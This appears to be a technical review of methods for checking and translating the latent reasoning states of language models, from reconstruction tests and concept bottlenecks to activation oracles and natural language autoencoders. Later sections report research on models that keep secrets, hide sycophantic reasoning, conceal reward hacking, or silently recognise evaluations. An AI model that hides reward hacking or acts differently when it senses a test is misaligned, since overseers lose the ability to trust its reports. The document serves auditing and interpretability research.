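Even SIM-CoT's decoder can calculate part of a step itself. During training it receives the correct earlier tokens of each step, so once it has "12 × 3 =" it can calculate 36 even if the vector doesn't encode 36. The main model answers from the vectors and never reads the decoder's text, so a separate causal test is needed to show whether the answer depends on the information the decoder extracts. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that models lose responsiveness to counterfactual changes when their reasoning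 becomes fully latent, and tests whether supervising each latent step preserves it.

### Rebuilding the question before answering

Yuan and colleagues use reconstruction on each new question, in a method called ReLAT. It works as follows:

1. *Add temporary weights.* The language model's own weights $W_0$ stay fixed. ReLAT adds small adjustable matrices, so that a layer uses $W_0 + BA$, and only $B$ and $A$ can change.
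2. *Produce 16 latent vectors.* The model reads the question and scores every token in its vocabulary. It doesn't pick one. It turns the scores $\ell_j$ into probabilities and uses them to average all the token embeddings:

$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}(\ell_j/\tau), \qquad \hat{e}_j = \alpha_j^\top W_{\text{emb}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread. The model takes each average as its next input, much as in Soft Thinking, until it has 16 averages.

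3. *Rebuild the question.* The same model, with the same temporary weights, receives the 16 vectors without the question and predicts the question's tokens.
4. *Score the result.* The loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k \in M} \log P_{\theta,\phi}(q_k \mid \hat{e}_1, \dots, \hat{e}_{16}, q_1, \dots, q_{k-1})$$

   where $q_k$ is token $k$ of the question, $\theta$ is the fixed weights and $\phi$ the temporary ones. The mask $M$ restricts the sum to the question itself and excludes padding and template text.

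5. *Update.* Averaging the embeddings, unlike picking a token, lets the error pass back through all 16 vectors. An optimiser then adjusts the temporary weights.
6. *Repeat.* ReLAT goes through steps 2 to 5 a total of 16 times.
7. *Answer.* The adapted model receives the original question and generates an answer.
8. *Reset.* The temporary weights return to their starting values before the next question.

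The loss is easier to reduce than "rebuild the question" suggests, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one. The loss also weights every token equally. In a long booking request, the model could predict the grammar and the flight details well but get "peanut" wrong, and the total loss would hardly change.

ReLAT has no loss threshold either. It answers after 16 updates whatever the loss is, so it wouldn't stop a booking assistant that had failed to recover the allergy. A developer could add a threshold, but would first have to find out what loss a missing allergy produces.

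### Results and cost

Yuan and colleagues compared ReLAT with LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of a model pass on their internal states without checking them. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Subject | Ordinary model | LatentMAS | ReLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 50.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 46.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
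| MedQA | Medicine | 53.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 64.8 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 39.9 | 45.5 | 48.0 |

The headline result is a rise from 56.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so LatentMAS solved 17 and ReLAT solved 22. If ReLAT solved the same 17 and five more, the methods differed on only five problems. Two equally good methods would have a one in 16 chance of all five differences favoring the same method. On AIME 2025, ReLAT's gain over LatentMAS was three problems. On AIME 2024, it was two problems with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and one with the 14-billion-parameter version.

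The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the temporary weights. Yuan and colleagues tried four rates on the same AIME problems. On AIME 2024, the adapted model solved 19, 22, 18 and 16 problems as the rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The published score is the best of the four. At the next lower and higher rates, the lead over LatentMAS shrinks to one or two problems. Scores on AIME 2025 varied less, at 18, 19, 19 and 16. They also varied the number of latent vectors and found that four were too few and that 32 did no better than 16.

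The averages over all five benchmarks are better evidence that some part of the method helps. ReLAT had the highest average on all four models tested, including one outside the Qwen3 series, where LatentMAS did worse than the ordinary model.

This accuracy takes more time. On AIME 2024, an ordinary answer took 434 seconds, while a ReLAT answer took 1,168 seconds and used about 7% more memory. Yuan and colleagues note that ReLAT used 84% fewer tokens than Self-Refine, a method in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. But ReLAT's 16 rounds of weight updates take computing time without producing written tokens, so the token count understates how much computation it needs. A useful comparison would give the ordinary model the same 1,168 seconds, perhaps to solve each problem two or three times and take the most common answer.

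### What a recovered question establishes

The main problem with treating ReLAT as evidence for faithful latent states is that the adapted model answers from the original question, without the 16 vectors. It reasons in ordinary text, because the prompts for the maths and science questions ask it to work step by step. Only the temporary weights carry over from the reconstruction loop, so the extra AIME problems it solves must be due to those weights. The vectors may have become more faithful, but the accuracy gain isn't evidence that they did.

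Other results suggest that adapting the weights to each question helps by itself. In a control experiment, Yuan and colleagues made the same number of updates but trained the model to predict the question directly, without latent vectors. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MedQA from 53.0% to 67.2%, about two-thirds of ReLAT's gain. On MBPP+, a different adaptation method that doesn't reconstruct the question reached 76.2%, half a percentage point below ReLAT.

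Going through the vectors seems to matter more on other benchmarks. The direct control scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 63.3% for ReLAT, and 40.4% on GPQA-Diamond, against 48.0%. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for checking the latent state. They may be right, but ReLAT also gives the model practice at reading its own soft vectors and passes each error back through 16 more steps of computation. The paper calls the control compute-matched, but it took 837 seconds per problem, compared with 1,168 for ReLAT.

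The loss could also fall without any improvement in the vectors. The model that rebuilds the question shares its temporary weights with the model that writes the vectors, and it trains on this one question 16 times, so it may memorize the question in those weights. An inspector who saw only the low loss couldn't tell whether the allergy was stored in the vectors or in the temporary weights.

Even a genuine reconstruction wouldn't show that the model had done any reasoning, because a state that merely copies the question also passes the test. The booking assistant could store the traveller's message word for word in its vector and recover every detail without comparing any fares. Yuan and colleagues accept this limit and call reconstruction a "structural check rather than a certificate of correctness".

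They describe recovery as a necessary condition, which is too strong if the aim is a correct answer. The total of 240 euros for the traveller's extras was enough to quote the right price, although nobody can recover the three items from it. There is good reason to insist on recovery when someone later needs to correct an item, but not when they only want the total.

Better recovery can make a latent state harder to use. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained an encoder to compress written solutions to maths problems and a decoder to restore them. They then trained a second model to generate a compressed solution from the question alone and answer from it. When they raised the number of vectors per solution from 8 to 32, exact recovery rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. Across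 66 encoder-decoder pairs, the correlation between recovery and the accuracy of solutions decoded from the second model's vectors was −0.12.

Ouali and colleagues explain that each detail the vectors preserve is another the model has to produce correctly. This applies to states the model must generate before anyone has written the solution, so it isn't an argument against preserving an allergy the traveller has already stated. But it does mean a developer can't choose between latent designs by their reconstruction scores.

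### Separating a better state from a better-adapted model

A stronger experiment would vary the vectors and the weights independently. Researchers could save ReLAT's vectors from before and after the 16 updates and give each set to the original model, without the temporary weights. The model can take them as input because they are averages of its own token embeddings. If it answers better from the later vectors when the question is left out of the input, those vectors preserve more of the question. If they still help when the question is included, they probably contain some useful computation beyond a copy of the question.

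The adapted model needs the opposite test, in which it answers each question with that question's vectors, with no vectors, and with vectors from a different question. If accuracy is the same in all three cases, the vectors contribute nothing to the answer. Ouali and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own system, where the model does answer from its vectors. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 40.6% without the vectors and to 5.9% with another question's vectors.

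Testing whether the adapted model can rebuild the question from the wrong vectors would show whether it had memorized the question. The comparison should also use far more than 30 problems, with a learning rate chosen on separate problems.

For the booking assistant, the decoder would have to learn from other travellers' requests and then stay fixed, so that it couldn't adapt to the request it was checking. The company could remove the allergy from some test requests before compressing them and keep the full originals for comparison. It would then count how often the decoder wrote the allergy anyway, and how often it left out one that the assistant could still use.

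## The case for building states from discrete, named parts

A reconstruction test needs a decoder because training determined how the vector stores the request. Some researchers would rather decide in advance which items a state can contain and how it stores them. An inspector could then look up the allergy by a known procedure, like reading the "Allergy" row of a table.

### Storing a table in one vector

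*Vector symbolic architectures* give every symbol its own long random vector and combine these vectors by fixed arithmetic. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the ideas to the late 1980s. It describes the version in Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995) as probably the most influential.

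Suppose the booking assistant has to store the dates of two flights. It can't simply add the vectors for "outward", "14 May", "return" and "21 May", because the total would be the same if the dates were the other way round. Plate's method avoids this in four steps:

1. *Bind* each role to its value. This turns the vectors for "allergy" and "peanut" into a new vector that resembles neither.
2. *Add* the bound pairs. The total is no longer than a single symbol's vector.
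3. *Unbind* a role to read its value. Unbinding "allergy" gives a noisy copy of "peanut".
4. *Clean up* the copy by comparing it with a stored list of all known items, the *clean-up memory*, and returning the closest match.

Plate binds by circular convolution, which has only an approximate inverse, so even a single pair comes back with some noise. The arithmetic is simpler in a later version that uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds them by multiplying number by number. With vectors of length four, it might look like this:

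| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Allergy | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Peanut | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Allergy × peanut | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

Multiplying the last row by "allergy" again gives (−1, −1, 1, −1), which is "peanut", because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. In this version, the noise comes only from the other pairs in the total.

A record has the same length as a symbol, so it can also be a value in a larger record. Plate stores "Mark ate the fish" inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", and an assistant could similarly store a flight inside an itinerary.

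### How many pairs fit

Take vectors of length $D = 1{,}000$ and a clean-up memory of 1,000 items. The state is the sum of $n$ bound pairs, with role $r_i$ and value $v_i$ in each. Unbinding the first role gives

$$r_1 \odot \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \odot v_i = v_1 + N, \qquad N = \sum_{i=2}^{n} r_1 \odot r_i \odot v_i$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. $N$ is the noise, a sum of $n-1$ vectors that look random.

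The clean-up memory scores each item by its dot product with this result, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The right item's lead over a wrong item $w$ is

$$(v_1 - w)\cdot(v_1 + N) = D - w \cdot v_1 + (v_1 - w)\cdot N$$

The average lead is $D$, because $v_1 \cdot v_1 = D$ and the other two terms average zero. The term $w \cdot v_1$ adds up $D$ random signs, so its variance is $D$. In the last term, each number in $v_1 - w$ is 0 half the time and 2 or −2 otherwise, so its average square is 2. Each number in $N$ adds up $n-1$ random signs, so its average square is $n-1$. The variance of the last term is therefore $2(n-1)D$, and the total is $(2n-1)D$. Measured in standard deviations, the lead is

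$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{(2n-1)D}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2n-1}}$$

| Pairs | Standard deviation of the lead | Lead in standard deviations | Chance that a given wrong item scores higher | Expected number of wrong items that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 145 | 6.9 | 0.0000000003% | 0.000000003 |
| 101 | 448 | 2.2 | 1.3% | 13 |

The last column is the chance multiplied by 999, the number of wrong items. With 11 pairs, the search almost always finds the right item. With 101 pairs, it still succeeds about 47% of the time, even though 13 wrong items should outscore the right one on average. This is possible because all 999 comparisons share the right item's score. When noise lowers that score, dozens of wrong items may exceed it at once, but when noise raises it, often none do.

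Longer vectors increase the lead. With 101 pairs, it is about 7.1 standard deviations at length 10,000, the length used in *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026). To maintain the lead as pairs are added, the length has to grow roughly in proportion to their number. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023), Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang prove bounds on the length that four such schemes need for related tasks, such as testing whether an item belongs to a stored set.

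This is an inefficient way to store data. Choosing one of 1,000 items takes about 10 bits, so a vector of 1,000 numbers that holds 11 values stores only about 110 bits. Plate accepts this inefficiency and recommends the method for small, coherent chunks of information, not for long lists. To store a longer sequence, he cuts it into chunks, gives each chunk its own vector and adds that vector to the clean-up memory. The clean-up memory then holds most of the extra information, so this design is partly a way of keeping an explicit record.

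### What clean-up can repair

Clean-up removes noise completely when it finds the right item, because it returns the stored vector instead of the noisy copy. Later steps then start from an exact value, which matters in long computations because noise can build up. For example, Plate describes a stack of items stored in one vector, in which each round of adding and removing an item further degrades the ones beneath.

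The method needs a list of every item the system might have to return. If the traveller is allergic to lupin but lupin isn't on the list, the clean-up memory can't return it. Plate therefore allows the clean-up memory to return no match when nothing on the list is close enough. With 11 pairs, the correct item scores 1,000 on average with a standard deviation of 100, while unrelated items average zero with a standard deviation of about 105. A threshold of 650 would reject the correct item about once in 4,000 reads and almost never accept an unrelated one.

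With 101 pairs, no threshold works well, because the best of 1,000 unrelated items scores about 1,030 on average, slightly more than the correct item. The system would often return an allergy that the traveller never mentioned.

Similar items cause errors even when there is little noise. Designers may want related things to have similar vectors, and Plate builds the vector for a person partly from features that all people share. Suppose the vectors for "tree nut" and "peanut" agree in 90% of their positions, so that their dot product is 800. If the traveller is allergic to tree nuts and the list contains only peanuts, "peanut" will score about 800 and pass the threshold. Clean-up then replaces the noisy vector with an exact "peanut", which removes the evidence that the match was poor.

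Clean-up also can't correct a mistake made before binding. If the assistant misread the message and bound "allergy" to "none", the memory will return "none" with a high score.

### Codebooks without names

In a vector symbolic architecture, a designer chooses the symbols. A neural network can learn its own through *vector quantisation*, which replaces each vector $h$ with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook:

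$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert h - c_j \rVert$$

The state is then the number $k$, say 417, instead of thousands of decimals. *N-Grammer* (2022), an early use of this idea in language models, clusters a model's input embeddings into codes and looks up pairs of neighbouring codes in a table.

The nearest-match search is the same as in clean-up and also removes small disturbances. A program can log code 417, count how often it occurs and check whether two states are identical. But the codebook was learned in training, so its codes have no readable labels such as "peanut allergy", and code 417 may not match any single idea that people have a word for.

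### Named concepts and information that leaks past them

A *concept bottleneck model* starts from the names. People label training examples with concepts, and the network learns to predict these concepts before it predicts anything else. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, the model is a composition of two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

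Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted concepts, and $\hat{y}$ is the final answer. For a booking, $\hat{c}$ might include "has an allergy" and "has a fixed budget", and $\hat{y}$ might be the choice of airline. Since $f$ receives only $\hat{c}$, an inspector could correct a wrong concept and see the airline change.

This should be a strict bottleneck, but the predicted concepts are usually decimals, not yes-or-no answers. The decimals can carry extra information, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the network learns to give "has an allergy" a value of 0.97 when the traveller pays for herself and 0.93 when her employer pays. An inspector would read both as "yes", but $f$ could use the difference to choose a more expensive airline when her employer pays.

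*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes *task leakage* by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ and the true concept $C_i$ reveal about the answer $Y$:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Predicted concepts can also carry information about each other. Some designs go further and give $f$ an extra input that bypasses the concepts.

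Leakage can occur even when the model predicts the concepts accurately. In the example, the model is right about the allergy every time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage starting with the concepts least related to the task. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the predicted values give better answers, they must contain extra information.

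A second test, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 88%, the surplus is 8 points. Correcting a concept by hand can then make the answers worse, because replacing 0.93 with 1 removes the hidden information about who pays.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured four designs on one training run. On leakage from concepts to the task, a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic version scored 0.108, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.002. ECBM's concepts leaked almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image and not from those concepts, so editing them would be a poor way to control the answer.

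Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents extra information from passing through in the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this "hard" version as an ad hoc bottleneck. But rounding also makes the choice of concepts more important. If the list has no entry for a passenger who uses a wheelchair, a hard bottleneck drops that fact, while a soft one may carry it inside another concept's value, where nobody would look for it. Richer concept vectors recover some of the lost accuracy, but the same paper notes that they tend to leak more information.

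### Symbols that a network learns for itself

The Lngram method lets a network learn symbols and uses them to look things up. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, wanted to spare language models the work of recognising familiar phrases through several layers of computation. Lngram converts each hidden vector into many short codes in parallel, on separate *routes*. It works as follows:

1. A learned projection produces four numbers for each route, such as (0.7, −1.2, 0.3, −0.4).
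2. Positive numbers become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. Counting the bits as 1, 2, 4 and 8 turns them into the symbol $1 + 4 = 5$. Each route has 16 possible symbols.
3. The last two or three symbols on a route form an address in a table. If the last three are 5, 12 and 3, the address on the first route is $5 + 12 \times 16 + 3 \times 256 = 965$.
4. The model reads the vector stored at that address, weights it by how well it fits the context, and adds the result to the hidden vector.

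The lookup is exact, so an inspector can record which table entries the model read. But a small disturbance can still change a symbol by moving a projected number from just above zero to below it.

Adding the table didn't reduce accuracy. In models with 2 billion total parameters, the average over five language benchmarks rose from 51.5% to 52.9%, and in an 8-billion-parameter pair, the average over six rose from 48.5% to 49.5%. But the original hidden vector continues to the next layer alongside the table's output. The symbols influence the computation, but information can also bypass them, so the model may still have information about the allergy even if no symbol reflects it.

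Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram v2*, examined what the symbols mean. They used a 2-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, with 128 routes in each of two layers. For a new image, a reader program received only the 128 symbols. It found the ten reference images whose symbols differed on the fewest routes, and predicted that the new image contained the same things. The researchers compared this with the same procedure on the full hidden vectors:

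$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{score from symbols} - \text{baseline}}{\text{score from vectors} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline used only facts such as an image's source and the position within the image. For objects in one part of an image, the deeper layer's scores were 0.268 from symbols, 0.403 from vectors and 0.008 for the baseline, so the symbols retained about 66% of the vectors' gain over the baseline. Across the three tasks and two layers, this share ranged from 66% to 84%, and it was lower in the deeper layer for each task.

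The conversion to symbols preserved most of the information this reader could find in the vectors, but individual symbols were much less informative. Symbol 10 on one route, a published example of a clear meaning, raised the chance of a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%, so an inspector who translated it as "giraffe" would be wrong almost four times out of five. On another route, a symbol associated with people raised the chance of a person from 53.6% to only 63.3%.

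About 66% of the associations that Zheng and colleagues could retest held up on new images. But adding together the effects of individual symbols retained only 32% to 55% of the score, less than the reader got by matching whole sets of symbols. The meaning is spread across routes, so a dictionary with one entry per symbol would miss much of it. The reader is also a decoder that needs thousands of labelled images, and it risks errors on cases unlike those examples.

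Discrete tokens are even harder to understand when they are invented for reasoning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds reserved tokens with no prior meaning to a language model's vocabulary. During a warm-up phase, the model learns to produce short sequences of these tokens with help from written reasoning. It then learns to produce them from the prompt alone, before it answers in ordinary words.

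For the booking, such a sequence might be "token 17, token 4, token 52". An inspector could copy it without error, store it, or replace token 4 with token 9 and run the model again, but would still not know whether token 17 stands for the allergy, the budget, or some mixture that depends on the token after it. Collecting statistics might produce a rough dictionary, as with Lngram, but further training could make it outdated. Clean-up memory avoids this problem only because someone named each symbol and the arithmetic preserves what each name refers to.

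### One state that people and the model share

Even a state with clear names can mislead if the model also keeps information elsewhere. The traveller might delete "peanut" from her profile while a cached vector still holds it. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes a design in which the entries a person sees and edits are the only lasting record of past interactions that the model can use. The model updates the entries during a conversation, and a person can rewrite, retire or restore any of them.

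They state the requirement in terms of histories. If two histories $H$ and $H'$ leave the system in the same state, its future behaviour must be the same whatever happens next:

$$S(H) = S(H') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same distribution of future behaviour}$$

To test this, someone saves the model's fixed weights and its state, loads both into a fresh process, and gives the original and the copy the same next input. With the same random numbers, both should produce the same output and next state. If the original mentions the allergy on the airline's form and the copy doesn't, the allergy was stored in a cache or log outside the saved state.

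The result of the test depends on what the copy is asked to do. A hidden note about the allergy wouldn't affect a flight search, so the copy would pass until someone tested it on the form. The test also doesn't require the state to be readable, because a system that saved one long opaque vector and used nothing else would pass too.

A further check traces each answer to individual entries. In Park and colleagues' small test model, each entry $i$ adds a contribution $L_i$ to the scores of the possible answers. One extra term, $L_\perp$, supports the answer that no entry applies. The *path-completeness error* is the difference between the model's actual scores $L$ and the sum of the logged contributions:

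$$\epsilon_{\text{path}} = \left\lVert L - \left(L_\perp + \sum_i L_i\right) \right\rVert$$

Suppose the allergy entry adds 4.1 to the score for "peanut" and everything else adds 0.3. If the actual score is 4.4, the log is complete. If it is 5.0, the other 0.6 came from a route the log doesn't cover.

In the test model, the error is zero because the program calculates the scores by adding up these contributions. That guarantee is useful, but it isn't an experimental finding. Deleting an entry that contributes 4.1 wouldn't necessarily lower the score by 4.1, because the entries share a fixed total of attention and the others would gain weight.

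Readers also can't tell from a complete log which information inside an entry mattered. The test model stores each entry as vectors and decodes them into a key and a value for people to read. A vector could in principle hold more information than its label, just as a predicted concept can. The researchers restrict the labels to a fixed set of categories, which lets them check whether an edit is preserved after it is encoded into vectors and decoded again.

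The experiments are small. In one, the model stored eight facts, one for each of four keys in two contexts, with 16 possible values. This is like storing a traveller's seat preference for business trips separately from her preference for holidays. Park and colleagues trained the model five times and asked 512 questions each time. When every fact came with its context, four of the five trained models answered every question correctly. The fifth scored 48.6% and opened about four entries instead of eight, apparently because it had merged the contexts. When the context came only once, at the start of a block of facts, all five answered every question correctly.

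The researchers then withdrew all the entries for one context. Restoring them brought back the original answers in every run. While the entries were missing, however, the models that had kept the contexts apart answered from the other context and never reported that they lacked support for an answer. An assistant that did this after an allergy entry was retired might fill in the form with details from a different trip.

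Park and colleagues also examined an earlier version of the system that stored when each value had been written. A separate reader with 385 parameters could recover the first value, the latest, a numbered earlier one, or the value at a given time, with at least 98% accuracy. This shows that the state contained the history, but they point out that the model may not have used it this way to produce its own answers.

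A more realistic test used 44 cases from recorded conversations in which a user gave a value and later changed it. A learned component selected four entries for an existing language model to read. In one condition, the system left the old value out of a single prompt, and in the other, it retired that value's entry in the stored state.

| | Left out of one prompt | Retired in the state |
|---|---|---|
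| Old entry returned on the next turn | 31 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Correct current value on the next turn | 19 to 23 of 44 | 29 to 31 of 44 |
| Recovered the earlier value when asked | 0 of 44 | 14 to 17 of 44 |

The ranges cover three language models. Retiring the entry clearly worked better than leaving it out of one prompt, but the comparison favours retiring because the omission was never meant to last. An ordinary database that marked old entries as retired might do just as well. The system also showed the same view after saving and reloading in all 44 cases, although it doesn't yet save where entries came from, how important they are or how often the model has used them.

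Park and colleagues present the test model as evidence that part of their design can work in a narrow setting, and they leave free-form language as an open problem. The save-and-restore test also holds the model's weights fixed. If training had taught the assistant to favour one airline, both the original and the copy would favour it, and the preference would not appear in the traveller's record.

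## The case for translating latent states into text afterwards

A state built from named parts can hold only what its designers planned for. With translation, the model computes in whatever vectors training produces, and a separate tool puts those vectors into words. For the booking assistant, the tool might take a vector from the middle of a fare search and write "passenger has a peanut allergy; airline not yet told". The assistant doesn't change, so it loses no performance, and the method works on models that already exist. But the translation has to be right, and there is usually no correct one to compare it with.

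### Single words and single questions

The simplest tool, the *logit lens*, takes the matrix $W$ that scores the vocabulary at the top of the stack and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{softmax}(W h_t^{(l)})$$

If "peanut" and "allergy" rank highest at layer 20, the vector probably relates to a peanut allergy. But the weighted list of tokens for "has a peanut allergy" could look much like the one for "has no peanut allergy". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases by computing a direction for each candidate phrase and scoring how well that direction matches the vector.

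A *linear probe* answers one question that someone has chosen in advance. A developer collects vectors from several thousand bookings, labels each by whether the passenger has an allergy, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{allergy}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum has little room to invent anything, though it may pick up something that merely goes along with allergies, such as talk about food. Probes also go out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that when a small model continued training, probes fitted to it fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, and a simple linear correction restored the probes. The larger drawback is that a probe for allergies can't reveal a wheelchair.

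### Asking a model about a vector

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's vectors (its *activations*) as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Does the passenger have an allergy?" After an early layer of the oracle, a program adds one vector $v_i$ to the hidden vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

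$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the point the vector came from.

Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, where a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. These results show that the oracles can recover information absent from the prompt, even from fine-tuned models, whose vectors they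 had never seen in training.

Later tests on less artificial problems gave worse results. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested an oracle on reasoning in which a model had changed its answer to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this from honest reasoning. It also couldn't identify what confused a model about a logic puzzle that was missing a key fact. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the text, they found that its correct answers were mostly keywords from nearby text.

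*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the same work, reports some further successes. The oracle picked the right reason for a change of course from four plausible options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that read the same tokens. When a weak "pirate" vector was added to a model, the oracle also detected it before the model's text showed any change. The post suggests that training a model to keep a secret may add a similar constant vector, which would explain why oracles did so well on those models.

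Oracles are hard to score because of *text inversion*. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and then answer from that text. If asked about the booking, it might recover "I'm allergic to peanuts" and say yes. That answer would be correct about the message, but it wouldn't show an inspector who already has the message what the assistant is doing with it. The same project retrained oracles on better conversations and on vectors from more layers, and its summary post, *Building better activation oracles*, calls the capability gains marginal.

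### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question can itself suggest the answer, and its training needs vectors whose content somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both. Working at Anthropic, they trained one model to describe a vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Each training step goes as follows:

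1. The target model reads some text. A program takes the vector $h$ at one position from one layer $l$, usually about two-thirds of the way up, and scales it to length one.
2. The *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The vector, rescaled, replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$, made up of four or five short snippets.
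3. The *reconstructor*, another copy that stops after layer $l$, reads only $z$ inside a fixed prompt. A learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at $h$.
4. Both models learn from the error. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its guess closer to $h$. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer guess.

Together they minimise

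$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

which compares the error with that of always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$. If the average vector gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor 0.15, the score is 0.70.

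This objective doesn't require readable text. In early runs, some verbalisers drifted into garble while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary describes the text leading up to a vector and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" there. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The warm start alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

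### Checks against known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests with known answers, such as whether a description reveals a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the full context would do well on all five tests, so the results show that the verbaliser improves but don't establish that it is needed.

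The researchers also edited descriptions to see how the target model's behaviour changed. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit", according to the verbaliser. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to search for training examples where the prompt had been translated but the answer had not, and they found some.

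The Russian case is strong because the faulty data exist whether or not the verbaliser is reliable. In a harder test, trainers taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in a reward model and conceal that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an autoencoder found the cause without access to training data in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, while agents with other tools almost never did. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the hidden behaviour, and some of what it wrote may have come from them rather than from the vector.

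### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The result most relevant to safety concerns whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses, used the verbaliser to describe the vectors there, and flagged a transcript if a grader found awareness of an evaluation in any of the 50 descriptions. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

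A 5% flag rate is close to the noise level. The same method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%, although both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. Small errors also add up, because a transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is. If the grader wrongly and independently flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts.

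The better evidence is that the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's vectors towards awareness of testing and fell when they pushed the other way. It stayed level or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. On a test about blackmail, however, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the verbaliser detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can be used to compare evaluations but can't show how strongly the model believes it is in one.

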